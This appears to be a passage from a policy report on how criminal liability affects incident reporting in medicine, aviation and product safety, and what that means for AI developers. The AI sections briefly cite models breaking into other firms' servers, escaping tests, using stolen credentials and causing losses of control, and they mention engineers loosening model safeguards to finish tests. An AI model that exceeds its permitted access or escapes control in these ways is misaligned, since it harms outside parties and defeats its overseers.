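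The government asked Norman Williams, a former president of the Royal College of Surgeons, to review how the law treats doctors whose patients die. His June 2018 report recommended that the GMC lose its power to demand reflective notes and its right to appeal against tribunal decisions. It also called for a clearer, shared understanding of when negligence becomes manslaughter. But it did not recommend a legal privilege for reflections, so the police and the courts could still obtain them. The report therefore gave trainees some reassurance about the GMC but very little about prison.

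Some trainees were still worried years later. *Factors Affecting Engagement With Portfolio-Based Reflection Among Internal Medicine Trainees* found a statistically significant link between trainees' engagement with reflection and their legal concerns, including how the GMC might use their notes. It suggests the Bawa-Garba case is the likely explanation, though a single survey cannot show what trainees thought before the case. In *‘I feel many of my reflections are forced’*, doctors who had trained abroad before joining British general practice also feared legal consequences, but their most common complaint was the time reflections took. Many also said they tailored what they wrote to satisfy the curriculum.

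### Stated fear and measured reporting

After the Vaught verdict, a leader of the American Hospital Association predicted "a chilling effect on the culture of safety", as quoted by CRICO, a medical liability insurer. The American Nurses Association issued a similar warning.

In mid-2022, Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at an academic hospital, who agreed that the publicity might affect whether nurses reported errors promptly. Some said they had been disciplined, or threatened with discipline, over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. But the researchers recruited through posters and word of mouth, which may have attracted the nurses who felt most strongly, and eight people are too few to show how common such fears were. They also did not count reports, so they could not tell whether these nurses reported fewer errors.

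Larger surveys show that fear of blame is common even where there has been no famous trial. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a study of hospitals in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, 50% to 60% of nurses agreed with not reporting an error for reasons such as blame, punishment or legal trouble. Research at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, described by Claims Journal (2016), found that staff were more likely to report if they expected the hospital to improve its systems instead of blaming individuals. Both studies relied on self-reports, and staff who like their hospital may describe their own attitudes and behavior too favorably.

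Pennsylvania has better data, because its hospitals must send patient-safety reports to a confidential state system. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, counted 326,672 reports for 2025, including those from surgical centers and other facilities. The hospital rates below cover the years around the verdict. The 2021 and 2024 rates are calculated from changes the state published.

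| Period | Hospital reports per 1,000 patient days |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 29.5 |
| 2022 (verdict in March) | 27.9 |
| First half of 2023 | 30.0 |
| 2024 | 32.5 |
| 2025 (preliminary) | 32.0 |

The 5.4% fall in 2022 is weak evidence that the verdict discouraged reporting, because it was the third annual fall in a row and the decline began well before the verdict. An update by Kepner also shows that the rate for the whole of 2022 was slightly higher than the rate for the first half. If the verdict had frightened staff into silence, the rate should have been lower in the second half. Reporting later rose well above its 2021 level.

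Two large hospital systems, Hackensack Meridian Health and the Cleveland Clinic, said staff reported more errors in the year after the verdict, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*. Hackensack thought staff had more time to file reports as COVID-19 receded. It had also made its reporting software easier to use and begun honoring an employee each month for catching a problem early. Hospitals where error reports had fallen might have been less eager to talk to a trade magazine.

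These figures are evidence against the prediction that one well-publicized prosecution reduces reporting, but they don't refute it. Reporting might have risen faster without the verdict, and some of the increase could reflect more errors. Kepner and Jones warn against reading too much into yearly changes, which may come from differences in how facilities report.

The totals could also hide a change in which events staff report. About 96% of Pennsylvania's reports in 2025 concerned events that did not seriously affect the patient, and few nurses expect to go to prison over those. Staff could report more of these events while not reporting the rare error that kills a patient. A better test would compare reports of serious drug errors in Tennessee and neighboring states, month by month, before and after the charges and the verdict. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

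The clearest effect was on how nurses worked. Theresa Collins, a travel nurse from Georgia, told KFF Health News that she would no longer override a drug cabinet for anything beyond basic saline, even if patients had to wait. Nurses in the study by Dekeseredy and colleagues said they had become wary of overrides and of doctors' spoken orders. Some of this caution may prevent errors, but the delay could harm a patient in an emergency.

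### Silence without prosecutions

Hospital staff were leaving most harmful events unreported long before the Vaught case. According to ECRI's *Event Reporting*, the US health department's inspector general found that staff had failed to report 86% of these events to their hospitals' incident systems, partly because they misunderstood what counted as harm. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a Massachusetts state agency, gives a similar figure of more than 85%.

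Criminal charges for medical errors were, and remain, "incredibly rare" (Fortune, 2022), so prosecutions can't explain most of this silence. If a notorious trial scared off one reporter in ten, hospitals would hear about roughly 13% of harmful events instead of 14%. Teaching staff which events to report could easily make a bigger difference. Staff who said they didn't realize an event counted are believable, because many harmful events are complications, such as a reaction to a correctly prescribed drug, and don't look like anybody's mistake. Some may still have given that answer because it was more comfortable than admitting fear.

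Staff also stop reporting errors if nothing happens after they report. A pharmacist interviewed for *Exploring multidimensional determinants of medication error reporting in China* had filed several reports, heard nothing back, and become reluctant to spend time on more.

Hospitals are more used to worrying about civil liability than prosecution, and a program in Michigan suggests that they may overestimate the liability that comes from disclosing errors. In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began investigating possible errors promptly, telling patients what it found, and offering compensation when its care had been at fault. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that after the program began, new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75. Total liability costs also fell.

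The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of the period. It measured claims and costs, not how many errors staff reported. Still, its results weaken the argument that telling patients the truth must lead to more lawsuits. The university also insured its own doctors, so it both decided whether to disclose an error and paid any resulting claim. An AI company could not take on an executive's risk of prison in the same way.

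### From nurses to AI engineers

Vaught's closest counterpart at an AI company is an engineer who sets up a test, uses a workaround that everyone else uses, and finds the next morning that a model has broken into another firm's server. Vaught had little in common with the head of a frontier developer, because she did not design the drug cabinet, write the override policy or decide what Vanderbilt told the government.

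The public usually learns of an incident only after an engineer tells a manager and the company's leaders decide to disclose it. Charging engineers could discourage the first step, and charging executives could discourage the second. At Vanderbilt, staff reported the error internally, but the hospital's leaders kept it from regulators even though prosecutors had shown no interest in hospital executives. The leaders presumably feared lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. AI executives would still have reason to fear all three even if they could not be sent to prison.

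The same case weakens the argument that executives need more protection than they have now. A nurse faced prison for an error she had admitted, but nobody went to prison for hiding it, which suggests, if anything, that the penalties fell on the wrong people. Legislators who want to hear about AI incidents have more reason to protect the engineer who reports one than the executive who receives the report, unless the engineer acted recklessly.

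Fear may not be the main obstacle to reporting among engineers either. OpenAI says the leaders who handled an alert shortly before the Hugging Face attack did not see why it mattered. Hospital staff, similarly, often failed to recognize what they should report. A clear internal list of reportable events, and a reply to everyone who files a report, might uncover more incidents at AI companies than any change in the criminal law.

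Where prosecution is a realistic threat, protection that begins only when a company files a report with the state comes too late for the engineer who must first decide whether to message a manager. The American patient-safety law protects staff earlier, because it forbids health-care employers to punish them for reporting in good faith to the employer so that it can pass the information on to a safety organization. Engineers would also need their own lawyers before talking to investigators, because the company's lawyer represents the company, which may be willing to let investigators blame an engineer.

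Prosecutors will also have to decide how to treat common workarounds. An engineer who reduces a model's safeguards to finish a test on time is much like a nurse who overrides a slow medication cabinet. If prosecutors called this reckless, engineers might refuse to do it. That caution would probably do less harm than it does in a hospital, because delaying a test is less likely to hurt someone than delaying a patient's medication. It could still do harm if engineers tested models so cautiously that they missed dangerous abilities.

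Hospitals can also learn from the remaining reports when many are lost. If fear suppressed a tenth of Pennsylvania's reports, the state would still receive more than 290,000 a year. The few frontier AI developers have publicly described only a few serious intrusions, so if one engineer were too afraid to report a new way for models to escape, the whole industry could fail to learn about it.

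## Aviation incident reports and their limited immunity

Hospital staff usually report mistakes to their own employer, but American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report theirs to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). People who admit a mistake to ASRS can avoid a regulator's penalties, but they get no protection from criminal charges.

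### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* recounts that the crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but that there was no system for warning other airlines.

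The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975. But the FAA recognized that pilots would not trust it with reports of their own mistakes, because it also fines them and suspends their licenses. It asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, describes what happened on a form with a strip at the top for the pilot's name and contact details. Two analysts screen the report within five working days, and one may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip, returns it and keeps no copy. It also removes other identifying details and destroys the original report, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

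The returned strip is the pilot's receipt. The FAA promises not to use ASRS reports to punish anyone, but it may learn of the same violation elsewhere, for instance from a controller. The pilot can then produce the receipt and avoid a fine or suspension. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
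- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still record that the pilot broke a rule. But filing a report has little downside for the pilot, and the receipt is most useful when the FAA seems likely to learn of the violation anyway.

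NASA sends reports of accidents to accident investigators and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, without removing the reporter's name. An executive worried about prison would therefore be unwise to confess a crime to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Few pilots have had reason to worry about the limits of this immunity, because American prosecutors have rarely charged anyone over an aviation accident. The psychologist Patrick Hudson quotes a congressional note from 2000 in *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament. According to the note, American air carriers had been involved in 306 accidents since 1982, and none had led to a prosecution until the ValuJet crash of 1996.

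ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It received 107,879 in 2019, 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and 106,087 in 2023. It has received more than 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from controllers.

These figures support the prediction that many people will report incidents if doing so has almost no downside for them. They don't show how much the waiver of penalties contributed, because the design also included confidentiality and independence from the regulator. Some of the growth may come from airlines forwarding copies of reports that employees filed with them, rather than from greater candor. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong.

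### Denmark's 2001 law

Denmark and the Netherlands come closer to a test, because the legal risk of reporting changed in both countries at about the same time. Danish air traffic controllers had kept quiet about aircraft that came too close together, because they feared sanctions. In 2000, the chairman of their association explained the problem on prime-time television. Parliament responded with a law that took effect in August 2001.

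SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) describes a system in which pilots, controllers and mechanics who report an incident within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, while those who fail to report it can be fined. Anyone who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offense. The immunity does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse.

Pilots and controllers often witness each other's mistakes. If a pilot reports a controller's error, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting it too. The law therefore made reporting safer and silence riskier, which together favor disclosure in the worked example.

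Danish air traffic controllers' reports of aircraft getting too close together roughly tripled after the law, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. A much-repeated figure from GAIN Working Group E, an international aviation safety group, has reports rising from 15 a year to 980 in the law's first year. That comparison is badly misleading because the 980 also included such things as equipment failures and minor deviations from procedure. Hudson quotes the head of incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, who explained that controllers had previously reported only aircraft getting too close together.

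The Danish government's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records 3,617 reports across all of civil aviation in 2002. Reports about flight operations, which made up more than two-thirds of the total, had risen by over 75% compared with the old voluntary system.

Even these more modest increases are substantial, but immunity was only one of several changes. The same law made reporting compulsory and confidential. Naviair also briefed its controllers, set up a new investigation department and began giving feedback to everyone who reported. Controllers filed 20 reports in the first 24 hours, before feedback could have encouraged them, but they were already legally required to report. The Danish figures are therefore good evidence that the changes together increased reporting, though they are weak evidence about the effect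 of immunity alone.

### The Schiphol prosecution

In the Netherlands, prosecutors made controllers more afraid to report incidents. On December 10, 1998, in poor visibility, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 began its takeoff at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. The Delta pilots saw the 747 and stopped in time. An assistant controller had misjudged where the tow was, and the buttons on a new control panel were confusing.

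A prosecutor charged a trainee controller, the trainee's coach and the assistant with providing air traffic control in a way that was, or could be, dangerous. In August 2001 a court acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about $450 each, according to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*. In September 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment.

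Controllers then refused to report serious incidents, according to Job Brüggen, safety manager at the Dutch air traffic control organization, LVNL. In the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), he recalled their attitude as "I'm not going to write myself a ticket" and said that such reports roughly halved. Moxon gave the same figure in *Flight International*, citing the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol. The best source is CANSO's guide to LVNL's practices, the *Safety Evolution Guide*, because it gives the yearly number of reported incidents that air traffic control caused.

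| Year | Reported incidents | Stage of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Prosecutor decides on charges around the end of the year |
| 2001 | 36 | Two controllers fined in August |
| 2002 | 26 | All three found guilty in September, without punishment |
| 2003 | 27 | Case over |
| 2004 | 45 | Case over |

Reports fell by 42% from 2000 to 2002. The numbers are small, but chance is not a very convincing explanation, because five yearly counts would vary this much only about one time in twenty if reports arrived at random around a constant average. Air traffic control might have become safer, since LVNL had made 23 recommendations after the incident, but lasting improvements would not explain why the count returned to 45 in 2004. Air travel slumped after the September 2001 attacks, though by much less than 42%.

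Fear of prosecution is probably the best explanation, especially given what Brüggen says controllers told their managers. But this inference comes from one organization that strongly opposed the prosecution and was lobbying to change the law. The guide also gives no counts from before 2000, so readers can't tell from it whether 45 was a normal number for a year.

The Dutch controllers' case supports the prediction that one well-publicized prosecution for a vague offense can reduce reporting, even though the heaviest punishment was a small fine that the appeal court did not uphold. Pennsylvania's hospital reports showed no comparable fall after RaDonda Vaught's conviction. This may be because the Dutch controllers all had the same employer and job as the defendants. The Dutch offense was also so broad that, as Hudson pointed out, almost any incident worth reporting could count as a danger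 to aviation and give prosecutors grounds for a case.

Reporting recovered before the Dutch parliament gave reporters legal protection in 2006. By 2004, LVNL had taken its complaints to the press and was discussing the problem with officials and legislators. These talks may have reassured controllers, or the memory of the trial may have faded. Either way, the chilling effect seems to have lasted years rather than decades.

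Astrid Nienhuis, the prosecutor, believes the case was necessary because LVNL was trying to keep the police and courts out of its affairs. She also believes it laid the foundation for a fairer system. Relations did improve, and LVNL now tells prosecutors about serious incidents itself. The two sides also discuss real cases four times a year with others in the industry. But they might have reached this arrangement without the three convictions.

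### What European law protects

Under the Dutch rules described by LVNL (2024), prosecutors do not bring charges over an unintentional violation if they know about it only from a mandatory report. This protection does not apply if the person acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Even then, prosecutors may not use the report as evidence against the person who wrote it, though they may use it against others. They also need a judge's permission to obtain data from a company's internal safety investigation.

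Suppose a similar rule covered AI incidents, and an engineer filed a mandatory report that a model had escaped from a test. If prosecutors had no other source, the rule would protect both the engineer and the executive who approved the test, unless one of them had acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Because prosecutors could use the report against a grossly negligent executive, that executive might prefer that engineers not file one.

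LVNL says the Dutch rules served as a model for EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015. The regulation requires pilots, controllers, engineers and others to report listed events within 72 hours. Employers may not penalize staff for what they report, and authorities may not use a report in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against its author or the people it names. Governments also may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations they learned of only from a report.

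These protections do not cover willful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. The duty to refrain from proceedings is also subject to each country's criminal law, a reservation carried over from the 2003 directive that the regulation replaced. As a result, the regulation protects a pilot's job and license more reliably than it protects the pilot from prosecution. Member states can offer more protection, as the Netherlands does, but are not required to.

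### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so most pilots did not know it existed.

The day before the first crash, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that this crew left some of the most important symptoms out of the maintenance log. As before the TWA crash of 1974, a warning did not reach the people who needed it. But even a perfect report from the crew would have described only the aircraft's behavior, not the software that caused it.

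In November 2018, after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, a 737 MAX captain complained to ASRS that the flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The warning was useful, but Boeing's staff had known about the software for years.

One of them was Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. He dealt with the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed. Those officials believed that MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed conditions. In November 2016, Forkner discovered during a simulator session that it also operated at low speeds, and he messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. According to Boeing's January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, the two men then concealed the change from the FAA.

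Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid questions about MCAS. If the FAA had required simulator training, airlines would have paid more to introduce the aircraft, and Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a promised discount of $1 million per plane.

Immunity would probably not have changed this. ASRS waives penalties for pilots' inadvertent violations, and a separate FAA program forgoes civil penalties for manufacturers and other companies that report and correct their own violations. Neither could compensate Boeing for lost sales. If Forkner had corrected the FAA's mistake at once, he would not have needed immunity, because prosecutors accused him of deceiving the agency, not of designing dangerous software. According to the government, he did not correct it, even though the criminal law already gave him a reason to.

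Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a jury acquitted him of fraud after deliberating for less than two hours. He was the only person prosecutors charged. Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle a civil case over misleading statements to investors, without admitting wrongdoing.

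Hudson had warned years earlier that prosecutors tend to pursue the people closest to an event, because the evidence against them is clearest, and find it much harder to convict those higher up. Forkner was not a front-line pilot, but he had left a written record of what he knew. His case also shows employees the danger of writing down what they know.

The case against Boeing lasted much longer. Under the 2021 agreement, Boeing paid $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop a fraud conspiracy charge after three years if the company met their conditions. They gave Boeing no credit for voluntary disclosure. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025, the Justice Department agreed not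 to prosecute in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending.

The judge dismissed the case against Boeing in November 2025, although he doubted that the deal served the public interest. The victims' families asked a federal appeals court to revive it, and their challenge was still pending at the start of 2026. No Boeing executive has been convicted over the crashes.

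### Pilots and AI developers

Aviation, like medicine, produces many similar events, so NASA would probably notice that pilots were misreading the same runway sign even if half of all reports were lost. The losses of control that California alleges at OpenAI may also include enough similar events to reveal patterns, but serious intrusions are too rare for that.

AI incident reports are also harder to anonymize because there are few developers. Removing a pilot's name and flight number from a report hides the pilot among many thousands of others. But anyone who had followed the news could identify the developer from an account of a model breaking into another firm's servers, and colleagues could often guess which engineer had written it.

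Pilots and controllers usually know what they should report. The Danish regulator gave each profession its own list of reportable events. AI companies could begin with failures they have already seen, such as test environments with accidental internet access or models using stolen credentials. But such a list would quickly go out of date as models acquired new abilities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also points out that the investigation and analysis of AI incidents are still immature. An outside body might therefore be unable to interpret even a frank report.

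Aviation and AI differ most in their commercial stakes. A pilot who admits to misreading an instruction costs the airline little, and passengers will never hear about it. An AI developer that admits to losing control of a model may lose customers, help its rivals and invite lawsuits. NASA warns that even in aviation, companies running their own reporting systems may suppress information that would put them at a competitive disadvantage. An individual AI engineer's position is closer to a pilot's, although an engineer who owns company shares also has money at risk.

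This makes the aviation model more promising for engineers than for executives. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs, and they suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. A confidential channel could collect engineers' accounts of small failures. But what a company's leaders know about a dangerous model is more like what Boeing knew about MCAS, and regulators would need some other way to get that information.

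## Crimes of failing to report

Regulators can try to get information about safety incidents by making it a crime to withhold it. Several American laws punish people for failing to report an incident even if it was an accident. In that case, an executive can report the incident promptly without admitting to a crime, and risks prison only by staying silent.

In the worked example, suppose that the incident is no crime, so disclosing it costs the executive only the 12 in lost reputation. Hiding it costs 0.15M on average, where M is the loss from a conviction for concealment, and the executive discloses once M is above 80. Raising this penalty never backfires, because an executive who discloses faces no risk of conviction. But the penalty must be much larger if the incident is unlikely to surface, or if disclosure would force the company to recall a product or withdraw a model:

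| Chance that a hidden incident surfaces | M needed if disclosure costs 12 | M needed if disclosure costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 240 | 2,000 |
| 30% | 80 | 667 |
| 90% | 27 | 222 |

### Oil spills and self-incrimination

Section 311(b)(5) of the Clean Water Act requires whoever is in charge of a ship or an industrial site to notify the federal government immediately if they know that it has discharged a harmful quantity of oil or a hazardous substance into American waters. Failing to do so carries up to five years in prison, according to EPA, while a first conviction for the spill itself carries up to one year for negligence and three for a knowing violation. A manager whose crew left a valve open therefore risks a much longer sentence for failing to report the spill than for the spill itself.

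Because the spill can also be a crime, the rule raises a constitutional problem. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from compelling people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case, and a manager who must report a negligent spill or go to prison for silence seems to be under that kind of compulsion. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register for a gambling tax if he invoked this right, because registering would have helped to convict him.

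Congress dealt with the problem in 1970 by giving people who reported spills a strong form of use immunity. The wording, which appears in the Sixth Circuit's *United States of America v. Republic Steel Corporation* (1974), barred prosecutors from using a notification, or "information obtained by the exploitation of such notification", against the person in any criminal case except one for perjury or a false statement. If a ship's engineer phoned the Coast Guard about an open valve, a jury could not hear about the call or anything investigators found by following it up.

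The *Exxon Valdez* disaster tested this protection. In March 1989, Captain Joseph Hazelwood radioed the Coast Guard that his tanker had run aground in Alaska and was leaking oil. A state jury convicted him of negligently discharging the oil. An Alaska appeals court overturned the conviction in 1992 because he had reported the spill, but the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the immunity did not cover evidence officials would inevitably have discovered. His conviction was upheld in 1997. On that reasoning, immunity gives more protection to someone who reports a spill nobody else would have noticed than to someone who reports an obvious one, which is sensible if the aim is to uncover hidden incidents.

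Congress had meanwhile weakened the protection in 1990 by removing the words about exploiting a notification. Prosecutors still cannot show the jury the engineer's call, but they may be able to use evidence it led them to. This leaves room for a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that the government can compel testimony from someone who claims the right against self-incrimination only if it uses neither the testimony nor evidence derived from it against that person. But the Court has been more tolerant of reporting requirements that serve a regulatory purpose. In *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law requiring drivers to stop after an accident and give their names.

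Companies cannot claim the right against self-incrimination. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the Supreme Court reasoned that a corporation owes its existence and powers to the state, so the state may demand to see how it has used them. The rule also has a practical purpose, because most evidence of corporate crime is in the company's own records. *Braswell v. United States* (1988) extended the rule to a company president who feared that the records would incriminate him personally. He had to hand them over, but prosecutors could not tell the jury that he personally had done so. An AI executive could likewise refuse to testify but could not refuse a subpoena for the company's logs.

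Legislators can still choose to protect companies. Bell (1972), writing for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Mobil Oil*, held that the spill rule's immunity covered a corporate owner as well as individuals, but the 1990 amendment restricted it to natural persons. The U.S. Code's *Requirement to notify Coast Guard of release of objects*, a similar rule on objects that block waterways, also bars the use of an individual's notice against them in a criminal case.

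Neither version of the spill rule protects anyone from civil fines. In a 1978 Fourth Circuit case, the company Allied admitted several spills but argued that its penalties were in fact criminal, so the government could not base them on the company's own notifications. The Supreme Court rejected that argument two years later in *United States v. Ward*, a case in which the Coast Guard had fined an oil operator $500 after he reported a spill.

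Prompt reporting therefore costs a company the cleanup and a civil penalty. Hiding a spill saves money only if nobody sees the oil, so making it a crime not to report should lead companies to disclose spills. The number of reported spills is a poor test of that prediction. The duty to report and the criminal penalty for failing to do so both date from 1970, so a rise in reports could be due to either. The 1990 law, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, raised the maximum sentence from one year to five, but it also removed companies' protection and made many other changes.

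### Misleading the regulator about deadly cars

In August 2000, the tire maker Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tires, many of them on Ford Explorers, after treads separated at high speed and caused fatal crashes. Ford had begun replacing tires in Saudi Arabia a year earlier, but American law did not require it to tell the regulator about a foreign recall. Reporting the problem in 1999 might have brought the expensive American recall forward by a year.

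Congress responded with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which became law on November 1, 2000, according to the U.S. Code (2011). Its criminal clause is narrow. Under the U.S. Code's *Criminal Penalties*, prosecutors must prove both that the defendant violated the general federal law on false statements in connection with required safety reports and that the defendant specifically intended to mislead the regulator about defects that had already caused death or serious injury. The maximum sentence is 15 years, compared with five for an ordinary false statement.

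The Act also has a provision that FindLaw reproduces under the heading "Safe harbor to encourage reporting and for whistle blowers". According to PolicyRisk's *§30170 Criminal Penalties*, a person avoids the penalties by correcting the false report within a reasonable time, but only if they did not know that it could lead to a fatal or serious accident.

That second condition makes the safe harbor much less useful. The safe harbor protects an engineer who corrects the record after understating a defect without seeing the danger, but not an executive who understood that people might die. That executive has less reason to come forward, even though their information would probably save the most lives. The condition is easier to defend as just, because many people would object to letting off someone who had knowingly left drivers in danger.

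No well-known prosecution rests on this clause, though prosecutors may have used it in less prominent cases. In the most obvious later case, General Motors admitted in 2015 that it had failed to tell the regulator about a deadly ignition-switch defect. Prosecutors charged the company with wire fraud and with concealment under the general false-statements law, and agreed to defer the case. They charged no employee. Executives may not fear a 15-year sentence much if they never see anyone serve it.

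Comparing the number of defect reports before and after 2000 would not isolate the effect of the threat of prison, because the same Act also changed what manufacturers had to report.

### The Gree dehumidifiers

The Consumer Product Safety Act has produced clearer evidence of how executives behave when failing to report is a crime. Companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately if they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. The duty also applies personally to directors, officers and agents, as the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution* explains.

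Charley Loh was chief executive and Simon Chu chief administrative officer of Gree USA, a Californian company that sold dehumidifiers made by the Chinese manufacturer Gree Zhuhai. Both men were part owners of Gree USA. In 2021 Gree USA, Gree Zhuhai and a related company settled with prosecutors and agreed to Gree's *Statement of Facts* (2021), which quotes the executives' emails and describes their meetings. Loh and Chu, who were still awaiting trial, were not parties to it, so its account of their motives deserves some caution.

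| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 26, 2012 | Loh sees a video of a burning dehumidifier, the third reported fire in about two months |
| September 4 | He tells a Gree manager that units in the warehouse burned when tested and that he plans to inform the CPSC |
| September 10 | He warns Gree Zhuhai's chairperson that withholding the information could lead to criminal prosecution |
| September 19 | The Gree manager asks to delay any recall for six to nine months |
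| September 21 | Loh says Gree USA's officers have decided to report |
| September 28 | He threatens to report without Gree Zhuhai's agreement |
| Late November | He tells Gree that a lawyer has advised him to report all the fires immediately |
| January 23, 2013 | Gree USA passes on its insurer's suggestion to report and recall the product |
| March 14 | The companies make a first report, which does not mention the defects |
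| April 30 | A second report lists 19 fires but says the companies have not concluded that a recall is necessary |

Loh clearly knew about the danger, the duty and the threat of prosecution. He seems to have used that threat mainly to bargain over who would pay for a recall, which he thought could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Gree manager had said the companies should minimize costs and damage to their reputation, and that a delay until after winter would protect sales.

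From September 2012 to April 2013, Gree USA sold more than 87,000 additional defective dehumidifiers for about $9.5 million. In the same months, fires caused by defective units did at least $2.1 million of damage to consumers' property. The eventual recall covered 2.2 million units, and consumers have reported 450 fires and more than $19 million of damage in all. The CPSC has warned that four deaths may be connected to recalled units. An earlier recall would have given owners six more months of warning, though it could not have prevented every fire, because most of the recalled units were already in people's homes by September 2012.

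In November 2023 a jury convicted Loh and Chu of conspiring to defraud the CPSC and of failing to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison*. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and a $12,000 fine, and Chu to 38 months and a $5,000 fine. Both men appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). The companies had paid a $15.45 million civil penalty in 2016 and agreed to a $91 million criminal settlement in 2021, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Corporate Executives Are Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution* (2025).

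The most encouraging detail in the case is that Loh's lawyer told him to report at once. The chilling-effect hypothesis predicts that a lawyer would advise an executive facing prosecution to say nothing, but here the law made it a crime not to report, so reporting was the obvious advice. The advice had no effect for more than three months, perhaps because the threat of prosecution was still theoretical. Arnold & Porter's *For the First Time, Executives Criminally Charged* (2019) notes that the 2019 indictment appeared to be the first of any individual over these reporting rules.

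The case also shows a weakness in the worked example, which leaves out the profit a company can make by delaying disclosure, even if discovery is certain. Customers and an insurer already knew about the fires, so the defect was very likely to become public, and the example would predict disclosure. Gree's managers delayed because they wanted a few more months of sales. A frontier developer might similarly want to postpone bad news about a model until after the model's launch or a sale of shares.

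Making late reporting a crime can also discourage honesty once the deadline has passed. If Loh had reported on September 20, he would have revealed a product defect and faced a costly recall. By March, a complete report would have shown that he had known about the defects for six months, which was evidence of a felony. This may help explain why the first report left out the defects and why the second, according to the indictment, "falsely portrayed the Chinese dehumidifiers as safe and not defective". A period in which people could correct a late or incomplete report without prosecution would reduce this problem, provided it was too short for anyone to use it to delay reporting until after a sales season.

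A later case under the same law led to penalties only for the company. Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer, told the CPSC in 2010 that it knew of two fires involving its air conditioners, when it knew of at least 16. It did not recall the air conditioners until 2021, five years after one caught fire and killed a woman, according to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026). The company agreed to a $16 million civil penalty, and in April 2026 a court fined it another $8 million. By then it had permanently stopped operating, so the second fine may have had little effect on whoever decided to understate the number of fires.

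### Uber's security chief

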